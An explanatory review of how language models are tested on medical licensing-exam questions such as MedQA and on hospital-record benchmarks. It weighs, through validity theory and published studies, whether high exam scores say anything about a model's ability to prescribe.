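# Medical exam benchmarks, patient-record benchmarks, and the measurement of prescribing by language models

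## Medical exam questions as a test for language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and both doctors and patients now ask them medical questions. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The most common type in medicine is the exam benchmark, which consists of multiple-choice questions from the licensing or specialty exams that doctors take. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years. They found that 60% tested models on public exam benchmarks and the other 40% used hospital data. MedQA,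 a collection of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, was the most common benchmark in these papers.

The strongest models now answer about 97% of MedQA questions correctly, and people often call them medically competent on that basis. Is such a score evidence that a model can choose the right drug, dose and route for a real patient? Other tests are built from hospital records. In RxEval (May 2026), for example, the model must pick specific medication orders. Do these tests measure prescribing skill or predict the care that patients receive any better?

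### The licensing exam and MedQA

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three steps. Students usually take the first two in medical school and the last early in their hospital training. Alaa and colleagues describe the exam as a check of the baseline knowledge a person needs before being free to practice.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, turned questions of this kind into a benchmark called MedQA. Most of the group worked in computer science at MIT, and they were addressing a problem in language processing rather than patient care. Question-answering systems already scored near the maximum on popular datasets, and the comparable multiple-choice sets that required some reasoning covered only elementary or middle school material. Exams for doctors were much harder. The group collected 61,097 questions from the United States, mainland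 China and Taiwan. A "MedQA score" in an English-language paper or company announcement nearly always refers to the 12,723 questions in English.

Those questions were free to read online, and they include mock-exam questions alongside real ones. A MedQA score is therefore not a USMLE result, although people often treat it as one. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates and randomly split the English questions into 10,178 for training a model, 1,272 for adjusting it and 1,273 for the final test. They also shuffled the options and, to stay within fair-use law, deleted one wrong option from each question. This left one correct option and three wrong ones, called distractors, so blind guessing scores 25%.

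In a random sample of 100 English questions, 98 described a patient's condition first and 2 tested a bare fact. After reading the description, the examinee may have to name the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment, the next examination to order, the mechanism of the disease or the probable outcome of a therapy. In the sample from mainland China, 75 of 100 questions tested a bare fact.

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, shows a typical question on the *MedQA* page where it kept its ranking. A 27-year-old woman comes in for a routine checkup. She has a genetic disease with a mutation in a chloride transporter and a history of chronic bronchitis, and her brother has had similar infections and is infertile. The test-taker must choose which statement is most likely true of a vitamin deficiency that her illness could cause. The four options are blood vessels growing into the cornea;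 a combination of confusion, paralyzed eye muscles and unsteady movement; a condition that eating too many raw eggs makes worse; and a prolonged prothrombin time, meaning blood that is slow to clot.

The question doesn't name the disease, so the candidate has to recognize cystic fibrosis from the transporter, the lungs and the brother. The candidate then has to recall that cystic fibrosis damages the pancreas, that the gut then absorbs fat badly, and that vitamins A, D, E and K are absorbed along with fat. Clotting depends on vitamin K, so the last option is correct. The other options describe real deficiencies of riboflavin, thiamine and biotin, in that order, but these vitamins dissolve in water and the disease mostly doesn't affect them. These distractors are well made, because someone who has memorized the signs of every deficiency but misses the diagnosis still couldn't tell which option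 is correct.

The two examples that Jin and colleagues print have the same structure. One leads from painful urination to a chlamydia infection, the other from weakness in an arm and a leg to a gene mutation behind the nerve disease ALS. None of the three questions is about which drug to give. MedQA does contain treatment questions, and Jin and colleagues identified them as a weak spot for the systems they tried, because answering them requires first a diagnosis and then a decision about what to do. The search software often found textbook passages that helped with the diagnosis but none that helped with the decision.

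### From 37% to saturation

In 2020 the benchmark was very hard. The best system that Jin and colleagues tested, a language model with extra training on biomedical papers, got 36.7% of the English test questions right. A keyword search through 18 medical textbooks got 36.1%. Jin and colleagues gave no human score for comparison because, they said, human scores vary too much, from nearly perfect for the best students to failing for the weakest.

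Scores jumped with the arrival of chatbots. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, ChatGPT came close to the USMLE's pass mark of about 60% in late 2022, and its successor GPT-4 reached 86%. Such early figures are hard to compare because they come from different sets of questions. Vals AI tested old and new models on the same 2,000 randomly chosen MedQA questions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 58.47%, GPT-4 Turbo 81.99% and GPT-4o 88.16%. OpenAI's later "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored higher, with o1-preview at 93.01% and the full o1 at 96.52%.

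The top score has not risen since o1. In Vals AI's last table, dated April 16, 2026, o1 is still first, ahead of models more than a year newer. GPT-5.1 follows with 96.38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 96.37%, and the tenth model has 95.88%. The gap between first and tenth is about 0.6 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 2,000. A score like o1's has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way from chance alone, so the order of the top ten means very little.

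This is saturation, the state in which the best models all score near the maximum and a test no longer separates them. Vals AI gave it as the reason for archiving the benchmark, which it no longer runs on new releases. Its claim that almost all recent models score above 95% is slightly overstated. Only 13 of the 95 entries in its table reach that level, and some fairly new models fall short, such as GPT-5.2 (94.13%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.06%). MedQA can still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it is no longer useful for choosing among the strongest.

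The top scores of newer models are still about the same as o1's. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, ran 28 model configurations on the full set of 1,273 test questions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest with 96.86%, one question ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 96.78%. Both ran at a low reasoning setting. Missing images don't seem to explain the remaining errors. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that may refer to an image the model never receives, and excluding them raised the top score only to 96.91%.

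OpenEvidence, which offers an AI search tool to clinicians, claimed in July 2023 that its AI was the first to score above 90% on the USMLE, and in August 2025 it reported a score of 100% on that exam. In September 2026, it called its model Darwin the first to achieve a perfect score on MedQA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

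TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reported that Darwin answered only 660 questions, about half the number in the test set. On the same 660 questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, so Darwin led its closest rival by two questions. These rivals also did better than the slightly newer GPT and Gemini models that Freyer and colleagues ran on all 1,273 questions. The most likely explanation is that the 660 questions leave out many that models tend to miss. OpenEvidence itself cautioned that its benchmark results come from models working alone, whereas doctors use such tools as an aid, and said that it judges an answer by whether it helps a physician decide better.

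### Why researchers chose exams

Medical exam questions are appealing partly because testing a model on them is cheap. A script checks the letter the model chooses against the answer key, so no doctor has to read the answers. Freyer and colleagues paid less than 90 cents per 1,000 questions for each of their two best models. At that price, anyone can afford to test a new model on the day it comes out.

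Automatic scoring can understate what a model knows. Command R+ scored 2.65% in Vals AI's table, far below what guessing would give. Vals AI noted that the model had trouble with the required answer format and sometimes left out the letter, which probably explains most of the low score. Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.30% in Vals AI's table but 83.82% in the results of Freyer and colleagues. The two teams used different selections of MedQA questions, but that can hardly explain a gap of 40 points, and their results for other models, such as Kimi K2.5, agree to within a fraction of a point. Something else in the set-up must have differed. It is therefore worth checking how the testers collected the answers before attributing a low MedQA score to a lack of medical knowledge.

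Medical exams are also attractive as tests because they come with an answer key. Exam writers settle on one correct option in advance, so no panel has to decide afterwards whether an answer was acceptable. Decisions on a hospital ward rarely have one agreed answer, and two good doctors may well treat the same patient differently.

Medical exams also allow a comparison with people. "Passed the medical licensing exam" is easier to understand than an accuracy figure on a new dataset. Alaa and colleagues criticize this comparison. They trace the use of human exams to a tendency to think of language models as people, and they see no compelling reason to assume that an exam that works as a proxy for readiness in humans also works for a model. Unlike a model, a student who passes has also spent years with patients under supervision.

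### Hospital records as raw material

The main alternative to exam questions is a record-based benchmark, which takes its cases and answers from electronic health records, the digital files that hospital staff build up while caring for patients. These files hold laboratory results, imaging reports, diagnoses, procedures, notes and doctors' orders. Privacy rules make them hard to obtain, which is one reason so many record-based benchmarks use a single public database, MIMIC-IV.

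*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how MIT and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston assembled the MIMIC-IV database. It covers adults who came to the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. The version described in the paper contains 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients. The current release contains about 546,000 stays by some 365,000 people, according to *M3*, a paper on searching the database through a language model.

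The medication data are the useful part for studying prescribing. One table holds doctors' medication orders, each meaning a drug together with its dose and its route, such as by mouth or into a vein. A separate table holds what patients actually received, recorded by a system in which staff scan the patient's wristband and the drug at the bedside. The hospital began to introduce this system in 2014, and every unit had it by 2016. The two tables can look quite different. The records are also much less tidy than exam questions. For example, Johnson and colleagues plot the stay of a patient who came to intensive care after a cardiac arrest. On the fifth day, this patient had two active prescriptions for the blood thinner heparin at once, one for 1,000 units and one for anything from 1,600 to 3,500 units.

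To protect patients, the MIMIC team removed names and other identifiers and shifted all of each patient's dates by the same amount, which kept the intervals between events intact. Researchers can therefore still reconstruct the patient trajectory, the time-ordered list of what happened to someone in hospital up to a given moment, and have a model write the next order in the doctor's place. Access is free, but users must complete a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone. MedQA, in contrast, has been open to download since 2020, and Vals AI warns that the questions may have been in models' training data.

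## What must be true for an exam score to show prescribing skill

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or depression directly, so they infer them from test scores. They call such an inference valid if evidence and theory support it. Alaa and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks need the same scrutiny, because nobody can directly observe a model's "medical knowledge" either.

### Kinds of validity

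*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the distinctions between types of validity that most later work uses. Criterion validity is the degree to which people's test scores correlate with an outside measure of the same people's ability, such as their performance with patients. The test doesn't have to resemble the work it predicts. In the paper's example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may still predict something the employer cares about.

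A test has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the whole field of interest, so the test maker has to define that field first and then sample from it systematically.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. When no single outside measure or agreed field of content fully defines that ability, researchers have to assess construct validity by predicting what the scores should and shouldn't correlate with, then testing each prediction. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests of the same ability disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the researchers' idea of the ability, so a single disappointing correlation doesn't show which is wrong.

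Alaa and colleagues illustrate these three kinds of validity with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures the severity of depression. To test criterion validity, researchers compared its scores with clinicians' assessments and checked whether answers to its question on suicide predicted later attempts. For content validity, a 1982 study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well, covered two (sleep and eating) only partly, and left out agitation. For construct validity, a study of depressed inpatients found that their answers formed two groups of symptoms, psychological and bodily, and that both were associated with a biological measurement.

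Scores on a prescribing test could be compared with an outside measure, such as the number of errors that pharmacists find in a doctor's orders. The test's questions should represent all the orders that doctors write on a ward, including changes of dose and decisions to stop a drug. If the test measures prescribing skill, scores should rise with experience on the wards and depend little on reading speed.

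In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick combined these kinds of validity into one concept and argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, a licensing exam can be a good basis for deciding whether a graduate may practice, while the same questions are poor evidence about a computer program. He also argued that researchers have to test whether a score keeps its meaning from one group of test-takers to another.

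Messick also described two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The test can be too narrow and miss important parts of the ability, or the scores can depend partly on something irrelevant. The irrelevant factor sometimes makes a test too easy for certain people. His example is a sight-reading exercise for a musician who has already practiced the piece. A model trained on the MedQA questions would have the same advantage.

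The measurement theorist Michael Kane made validation more practical. In his method, the tester writes out the intended conclusion as a chain of inferences, then looks for evidence on the most doubtful ones. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to the method for medical educators, lists four inferences. For example, a student might write a prescription for an actor playing a patient with pneumonia. The examiner marks the prescription (scoring) and takes the mark as typical of how the student would do on other such cases (generalization). The school then assumes that the student would do as well with real patients (extrapolation) and lets the student prescribe with less supervision (implications). The decision to reduce supervision is supported only if all four inferences hold.

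### Five premises behind the claim

The same method applies to the inference from "this model scores 97% on MedQA" to "this model can prescribe." The inference depends on five premises, and we can say what would refute each one.

1. The answer key is right and the score is stable. Doctors could refute this by reviewing the questions and finding many wrong keys. So could a tester whose scores shift by several points after a repeat run, a rewording of the instructions or a switch to a comparable set of questions.
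2. The score reflects medical knowledge rather than other cues. This fails if a model still does well when it sees only the answer options, or if its score drops sharply on new questions of the same difficulty.
3. The questions sample the decisions that prescribers make. A comparison with the orders on a real ward would refute this if common decisions, such as adjusting a dose, hardly appear in the exam.
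4. The link between exam knowledge and practice found in doctors also holds for models. The clearest refutation would be models that match good doctors on the exam and prescribe much worse than those doctors.
5. The score separates the models under comparison. Saturation refutes this.

The premise about separating models matters only when someone has to choose between them, and it no longer holds for the strongest models on MedQA. The other four premises must all hold before a score can support a claim about even a single model. How much evidence they need depends on the claim. Claiming that a model knows a lot about drugs requires much less evidence than claiming that it can write orders without a doctor checking them.

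### MedQA against hospital cases

Alaa and colleagues surveyed the literature for work they presented in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and found no agreed standard benchmark. Developers of well-known medical models report scores on a few popular benchmarks, while much other research uses datasets made for a single paper. According to Alaa and colleagues, none of the benchmarks they surveyed started from a clear theory of what a model's medical ability consists of.

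They then tested MedQA against records from a large academic medical center. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and converted it to a standard code. They used the code to search the hospital's records for ten progress notes in which a doctor had named the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan," the part of a note that covers what is wrong and what to do about it. A model that answered the exam question correctly should also answer correctly for the matching patients, but on the hospital cases it had no list of options to choose from.

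Their main measure, α = P(correct on the real case | correct on MedQA), is the share of hospital cases a model got right among those whose matching MedQA question it answered correctly. A perfect exam benchmark would have an α close to 1. The first three columns of figures below come from Alaa and colleagues. The last is calculated from them and is accurate to within about five points if all the figures cover the same questions.

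| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on hospital cases | α (MedQA answer right) | Accuracy when MedQA answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

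Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on the exam. Because α is only a little higher than a model's overall accuracy on the hospital cases, Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct decision.

That comparison understates the link, because the overall figure already includes the cases that α covers. Comparing α with the last column is more informative. Biomerge got 49% of cases right after a correct exam answer and about 19% after a wrong one, so its exam answers did help predict how it would do on the matching patients. For GPT-4 there was almost no difference. But even after a correct exam answer, every model except Llama 3 failed on more than half of the matching cases, so a correct exam answer is a poor basis for trusting a prescription.

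Exam scores were an even worse guide to how the models ranked on the hospital cases. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA and first on the hospital cases. Rank correlation, which runs from -1 when two tests put the models in opposite orders to 1 when the orders match, is about zero for these seven models. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so part of its low score reflects missing answers rather than wrong ones, but the correlation is still only about 0.1 without it. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and these results are compatible with a fairly strong correlation in a larger group.

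The hospital cases may also explain part of the gap, as Cronbach and Meehl's warning implies. Two patients can receive the same drug for different reasons, so a question and a case that share a drug name may not require the same knowledge. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may not capture clinical similarity well. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now old. The experiment shows that hospitals can check an exam benchmark this way, but it doesn't measure the gap for a model of late 2026.

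To test content validity, Alaa and colleagues used software to pick out the medical concepts in the questions and in real notes, and sorted both into 15 kinds of clinical situation, such as diagnosis, managing treatment and judging whether a drug is safe. MedQA had too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment. Real notes also contained far more concepts, many irrelevant to the decision at hand, whereas exam writers include only what the question needs. This is direct evidence against the premise that the questions sample prescribers' decisions, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone matched questions to patients.

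Alaa and colleagues propose keeping public benchmarks but having hospitals test them against their own patient records. Each hospital would publish only the resulting validity scores, so no patient data would leave the hospital. Researchers could then rank the benchmarks by these scores and use the best ones to compare models.

Alaa and colleagues discuss the objection that a fixed benchmark goes out of date as new drugs arrive. They also consider researchers who would rather measure whether a model improves doctors' decisions, and others who prefer simulated conversations with patients. Alaa and colleagues reply that few researchers can install a model in a hospital, and that a simulation is also a constructed test that has to be shown valid. They say benchmarks that use real patient data have to be shown valid too, because their makers also make design choices. RxEval and similar tests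 therefore need evidence of validity as much as MedQA does.

### The case against exam benchmarks

Deborah Raji, one of Alaa's co-authors, made a broader case with other colleagues in NEJM AI in February 2025, calling the current benchmarks a distraction. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* summarizes their argument and includes an interview with Raji. They argue that real cases require finer judgment than exam questions do, and that one exam format can't cover tasks as different as summarizing a doctor's notes and answering a patient. The exams also reflect what physicians know but not what nurses and other staff know.

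Raji also worries about how people use the scores. She says much of the optimism about medical AI came from exam results and is now leading people to use these systems on real patients. The more a test differs from the situation in which a hospital uses a model, the harder it is to foresee how the model will fail there. She would rather build tests from interviews with clinicians about how they work, records of how people use a model in a pilot, and deliberate attempts to make it fail. She also wants hospitals to publish lists of the AI products they use.

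Science News cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data, and adds that very few tested whether a model could write prescriptions. In the survey by Alaa and colleagues, 40% of papers used hospital data, but that survey covered only the most cited papers, and studies with real patient data may well attract more citations.

Most of this argument concerns the premise about sampling prescribers' decisions, and that part is convincing. Some studies link doctors' exam scores to their later practice, so Raji overstates her case when she says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how even real doctors perform. Her argument doesn't need that claim, because a link in doctors wouldn't prove one in models.

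Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a total score counts every mistake equally. It therefore can't distinguish a model whose errors are harmless from one that occasionally picks a dangerous drug. Japan's medical licensing exam, for example, includes "prohibited" options, which a doctor must never choose in practice. GPT-4 passed that exam, but language models sometimes chose these options. Sun and colleagues also note that people aren't assessed by written tests alone. In the United Kingdom, future doctors must pass a practical assessment of clinical skills as well as a multiple-choice test.

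*The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, for benchmarks in general, the choices of data, tasks and metrics can each lead to misleading conclusions about how well a model works in practice.

### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

The hardest premise to test is that the link between exam scores and prescribing skill in doctors also holds for models. One indirect test is whether the same questions are hard for both people and models. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) did this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, using 839 four-option questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy.

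The study tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three versions of Claude 4.5 (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). Each of these six set-ups ran once with a neutral prompt and once with an "expert" prompt, making 12 configurations. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8% of all questions correctly. On the medicine exam alone, it answered 202 of 203 questions correctly (99.5%), while the average candidate got about 65%.

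For each question, García-Hidalgo and colleagues then compared the share of candidates who got it right, counting only those who answered it, with the share of the 12 configurations that got it right. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the rank correlation between these two shares was 0.40. It was lowest in medicine, at 0.30, and highest in psychology, at 0.49. On 147 questions, every configuration answered correctly but fewer than half of the candidates did.

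High scores may explain part of this mismatch, but they don't explain all of it, at least if the models' advantage is the same on every question. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, which leaves little variation in the models' results and could lower the correlation. To test this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated results with the same crowding near the maximum, assuming that people and models share one scale of difficulty and that models are better by a constant amount. The expected correlation was 0.63, and none of the 2,000 runs produced one as low as 0.40. The simulation also gave an expected count of only about 51 questions that were hard for people but that every configuration answered correctly.

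When models answered incorrectly, they chose the candidates' favorite distractor 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% that García-Hidalgo and colleagues expected from how attractive each distractor was to people. Models and people thus appear to differ much more in which questions they miss than in which wrong answers they choose.

Doctors with exam knowledge normally also have practical experience. If different questions are hard for models than for doctors, the models' knowledge is probably made up differently and may not come with the same practical skills. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that concepts developed for human abilities may not fit AI systems.

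But a model could find different questions hard than human candidates do and still prescribe well. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had no data on clinical performance and say their results don't establish it either way. They also had no second group of people to compare with the Spanish candidates. Doctors trained in another country might not agree perfectly with those candidates about which questions are hard, and without a measure of that agreement it is difficult to judge how low 0.40 is. The result is a good reason not to take the premise for granted, but it doesn't refute it.

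Faculty members agreed with the official answer key on 97% of the medicine questions in the Spanish exams but only 88% of the psychology questions, so a few percent of any exam may be open to dispute. Changing from the neutral to the expert prompt moved a model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average and 0.9 at most. The study ran each configuration only once, so it didn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs.

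Changing the exam questions may affect a score more than changing the prompt. OpenEvidence announced a perfect USMLE score in 2025, but its tool answered 142 of 172 questions from the Spanish medicine exam correctly, or 82.6%. In a *Nature Medicine* study covered by EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, it scored 89.6% on US licensing questions. These figures don't isolate the effect of the questions, because the tool's version and the way people ran it may have differed, but they do show that one headline score is a weak predictor of the next.

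The findings on irrelevant cues are mixed. Someone who knew no medicine and always picked the longest option would have scored 34.6% on the Spanish exams, well above the 25% expected from guessing. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that the models relied on such cues. They didn't test whether the models had seen similar questions in training, which is the more serious worry.

### The exam as a first filter

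An exam score can still help rule a model out, even if a high score is no reason to trust it. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks what would have happened if OpenEvidence's tool had done badly on the USMLE. People might have dismissed the exam as unrealistic or treated the result as a weakness to fix. The second reaction seems more reasonable, because a model that can't identify a dangerous drug combination in a clearly written exam question is unlikely to notice one among hundreds of laboratory values.

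There is some evidence that broad differences between models on exams carry over to other medical tasks. In results EMARKETER reported, the general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all beat two specialized clinical tools on licensing questions, and also on open-ended health conversations, where the margin was at least 14 points. The order among the general models was less consistent. Gemini led on the licensing questions, but GPT beat it by almost nine points on the conversations. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis in which three underlying abilities accounted for 82% of the variation in language models' results on 27 tasks. If abilities are that general, a model that fails badly on one medical test will often fail on others too.

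However, the filter has to be coarse. A hospital that considered only models scoring at least 55% on MedQA would have rejected Llama 3, the model that did best on the hospital cases of Alaa and colleagues. Since the leading models now all pass easily, the filter is mainly useful for weaker ones, such as small models a hospital might want to run on its own computers.

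## What exam questions leave out and how they can be answered by shortcut

A high MedQA score can mislead about prescribing for two reasons. The exam leaves out part of a prescriber's work, and a model can pick the right option without the medical reasoning that the question writer had in mind. Omissions are fairly easy to show by comparing the questions with the work on a ward. Shortcuts are harder to show, because researchers have to alter the questions and see whether scores fall, and a fall can have more than one explanation.

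### What the question writer has already done

In *Beyond MedQA*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort medical tests by the background information a model receives and by the form of the question. Exam questions usually come with what they call a precise background, a short text with few irrelevant facts, and a list of options. Doctors more often face a rich background, with a lot of irrelevant data, or an incomplete one, because they haven't yet questioned the patient or ordered tests. Their decisions are also usually open-ended. Xiao and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on the same dataset when they have to gather the information themselves.

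Suppose a 70-year-old woman is in the hospital with pneumonia. An exam question about her might take five lines, mention a penicillin allergy and ask which of four antibiotics is best. Her doctor starts from a record that may contain hundreds of laboratory values, and has to find the allergy and the few results that matter, some of which only make sense when compared with earlier ones. If her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, has doubled since yesterday, she may need a different dose from a patient whose level has been equally high for years. An exam question usually describes a single moment, and if a trend matters, the writer points it out.

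The doctor also has to decide how many drugs to order, whereas a MedQA question always has exactly one correct option. This patient may need an antibiotic, fluids, something for the fever and an injection to prevent blood clots. Each order needs a dose and a route, and both can change during the stay, for example when she is well enough to switch from an intravenous antibiotic to tablets.

Some important decisions are to withhold or stop a drug. If the woman takes ibuprofen for her knees, the doctor should probably stop it while her kidneys aren't working well, even though no one has asked about her knees. MedQA does include questions where the right answer is to give no drug, such as the one printed in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), where the correct option is "Reassurance." Question writers can also include doses or "stop the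 ibuprofen" among the options, but then the model only has to recognize a decision that someone else has already thought of.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many MedQA questions concern drug treatment. Jin and colleagues didn't sort their sample of questions by type of decision. The best evidence is still the comparison by Alaa and colleagues, which found too few questions on treatment compared with real hospital notes. But treatment includes surgery and advice as well as drugs.

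The missing number matters because a total score can hide a weakness in a small category. If drug treatment made up 15% of the questions, for example, a model could miss one in five of them, get every other question right, and still score 97%.

### Knowledge tests and practice tests

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, is the most systematic attempt to compare exams with more realistic tests. The reviewers searched four databases up to August 2025, screened 3,917 records, and classed 21 benchmarks as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge tests in the style of the US licensing exam, but 45% to 69% on practice tests. By task, accuracy was 85% to 93% for retrieving facts, 50% to 60% for clinical reasoning and 40% to 50%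 for assessing safety.

Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness." "Insufficient" is fair, but the two ranges alone can't show that the scores are misleading. The ranges cover published results from different tests and models, which Gong and colleagues didn't pool because the scoring methods varied too much. For instance, the practice tests include a score of 60% on HealthBench, which grades conversations against criteria that doctors wrote, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. Test makers can also make either type of test as hard as they like, so a model that gets 90% on an easy knowledge test and 50% on a hard practice test may be equally good at both.

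The top of the knowledge range is also out of date, since the review's introduction cites a score of 96% on MedQA for o1-preview. Ten of the 39 benchmarks had too little detail about their methods for a full assessment.

A comparison is more informative when the task stays the same and only the way the information arrives changes. Gong and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case summaries to 62.7% in multi-turn conversations with a patient. They also mention a set of 2,069 clinical cases on which general models did well with routine patients but had important gaps in specialized situations, such as drug interactions. This second finding is closer to prescribing than most of the review, and it suggests that an average over many cases can hide errors with drugs in particular.

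### From single questions to whole cases

A patient in the hospital needs a series of good decisions. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each decision right and its errors are independent, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of getting two in a row right. The chance falls quickly with more decisions. The last column of this table assumes a 97% chance of getting each decision right, which is roughly the top score on MedQA.

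| Decisions in the case | All right at 90% each | All right at 97% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 81% | 94% |
| 3 | 73% | 91% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 20 | 12% | 54% |

The assumption that errors are independent affects the result. A model that makes 90% of decisions correctly, with three decisions per case, could get 90% of cases entirely right if its mistakes all fell on the same few patients, but only 70% if no case had more than one mistake.

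In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) tested language models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, with 473 questions in total. Each case describes a patient and then asks two to four questions, such as one on the diagnosis followed by one on treatment. A case counted as correct only if the model got every question in it right. DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.9% of the questions and 79.9% of the cases correctly, while GPT-4o answered 83.5% of the questions and 65.6% of the cases correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 71.4% of the cases right, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 76.2%.

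Cha and colleagues also calculated the percentage of whole cases each model would get right if its errors were independent. The expected results, 76.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 64.4% for GPT-4o, were close to the actual ones, so the lower scores on whole cases are not evidence of an extra weakness in handling long cases. The test could not have detected such a weakness, because Cha and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation. A doctor who reviewed the cases judged that later questions depended on earlier ones in 156 of them, but a wrong diagnosis in the first question could not lead the model to the wrong drug in the second.

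On a ward, an early mistake can carry over into later orders, but new test results or a colleague may also expose it. The table could therefore understate or overstate the risk of error for real patients. Counting only perfect cases is also harsh, because a single harmless slip fails the whole case. Even with newer models, though, a small error rate per question can become a large one per patient.

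### Cues in the answer options

An answer cue is anything in a question or its options that points to the right answer without requiring medical knowledge. The correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others. Question writers also tend to create wrong options by varying the correct one, so the option most similar to the rest is often a good guess. Students learn these tricks as well, and on the Spanish specialty exams, picking the longest option would have scored higher than random guessing.

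In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model with no relevant knowledge can answer questions from cues. A doctor invented an organ called the Glianorex and outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote four-option questions about it, 488 in all. The models also translated the questions into French.

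Fourteen models then took the test without seeing the textbooks. They ranged from small open models such as Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, and two had extra medical training. They scored 63.8% on average, above the USMLE's pass mark. Two doctors who had recently taken at least one step of the USMLE tried 100 of the English questions. Each scored 27%, about what guessing would give, and they said they had mostly guessed.

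No model could have learned about the Glianorex in training, so the models must have got the answers from the questions themselves. In a closer analysis, Griot and colleagues found that models often relied on shallow cues, test-taking strategies and invented reasoning. The doctors had given the questions nearly full marks for quality, so experts can approve questions that contain such cues.

The result probably overstates the problem for MedQA. Language models wrote these questions and may leave more cues than human exam writers do, or cues that other language models can detect especially easily. Griot and colleagues used two question writers to make sure the result didn't depend on one of them, but both were language models.

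Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *It is Too Many Options*, using FreeMedQA, a benchmark that pairs multiple-choice questions with free-response versions. They hid increasing amounts of each question's text but left the options visible. With all the question text hidden, GPT-4o still chose the right option 37.34% of the time. The average accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B was only 6.7 points above chance.

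Even strong cues can't explain most of a top MedQA score. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and uses cues to guess the rest, succeeding 37% of the time, as GPT-4o did when it couldn't see the question. To score 97% overall, it would have to know about 95% of the answers. If its guesses were right 64% of the time, as in the Glianorex test, it would still have to know about 92%. This rough calculation assumes that the questions a model doesn't know have as many cues as the others, and it counts memorized answers as known.

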